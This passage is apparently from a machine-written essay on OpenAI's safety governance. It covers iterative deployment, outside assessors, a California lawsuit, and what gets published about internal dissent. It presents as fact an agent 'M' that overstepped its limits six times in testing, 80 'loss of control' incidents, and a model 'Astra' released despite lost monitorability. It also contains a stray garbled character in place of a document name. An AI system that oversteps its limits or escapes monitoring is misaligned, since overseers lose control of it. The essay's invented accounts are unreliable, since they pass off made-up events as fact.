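The replies Mowshowitz quotes came from individual employees. Joshua Achiam called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices adequate for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who writes as roon, defended iterative deployment, the policy of releasing models in steps and learning from their use. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had expressed regret for helping to popularise the idea, and roon replied that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned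 this through iterative deployment.

Brundage's more careful version of the point is persuasive. He accepts releases that teach people something they could not learn otherwise, but objects to releasing a model with flaws the developer already knows about, which speeds up sales rather than learning. By that test, a restricted release of agent M to find out how often it oversteps in real work would be legitimate, but a full release after the evaluator found six violations would not.

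OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors address part of Robinson's criticism in practice, although the company linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. All four organisations specialise in AI, so the agreements do not supply what he found missing. California took up the cultural complaint in a lawsuit in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

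Robinson's criticism is a reason to put less trust in every safety report from the same process, though it does not show that any particular model is unsafe. It applies especially to Astra, because the person who led the writing of that model's safety report also thinks the organisation behind it is not careful enough.

### Disagreements that stay inside the company

The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to documenting its justification for accepting a risk and to publishing the results of its assessments. It does not commit OpenAI to publishing a split within the Safety Advisory Group or a recommendation that the leadership rejected. The September guidelines give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to safety cases. 卜 describes a duty to inform the public, but it concerns investigations of serious incidents. Outsiders might therefore never learn what a dissent report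 said, whether or not it changed a decision.

This makes the published decisions hard to learn from. When OpenAI released Astra, somebody presumably judged that the improvement on the internal test and the access restrictions outweighed the loss of monitorability. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone disagreed, which finding would have changed the decision, or whether reviewers set a limit before seeing the results. The same is true of the decision to end the August hold.

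Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a full account of how a model attacked a simulated target, or of which safeguard failed to stop it, could help an attacker. But a developer could safely publish the date it received an outside result, the limit it had set for a test, the number of reviewers who objected, and a short answer to each objection. For Astra, the date OpenAI received AISI's result would show whether OpenAI had that result when it made its decision.
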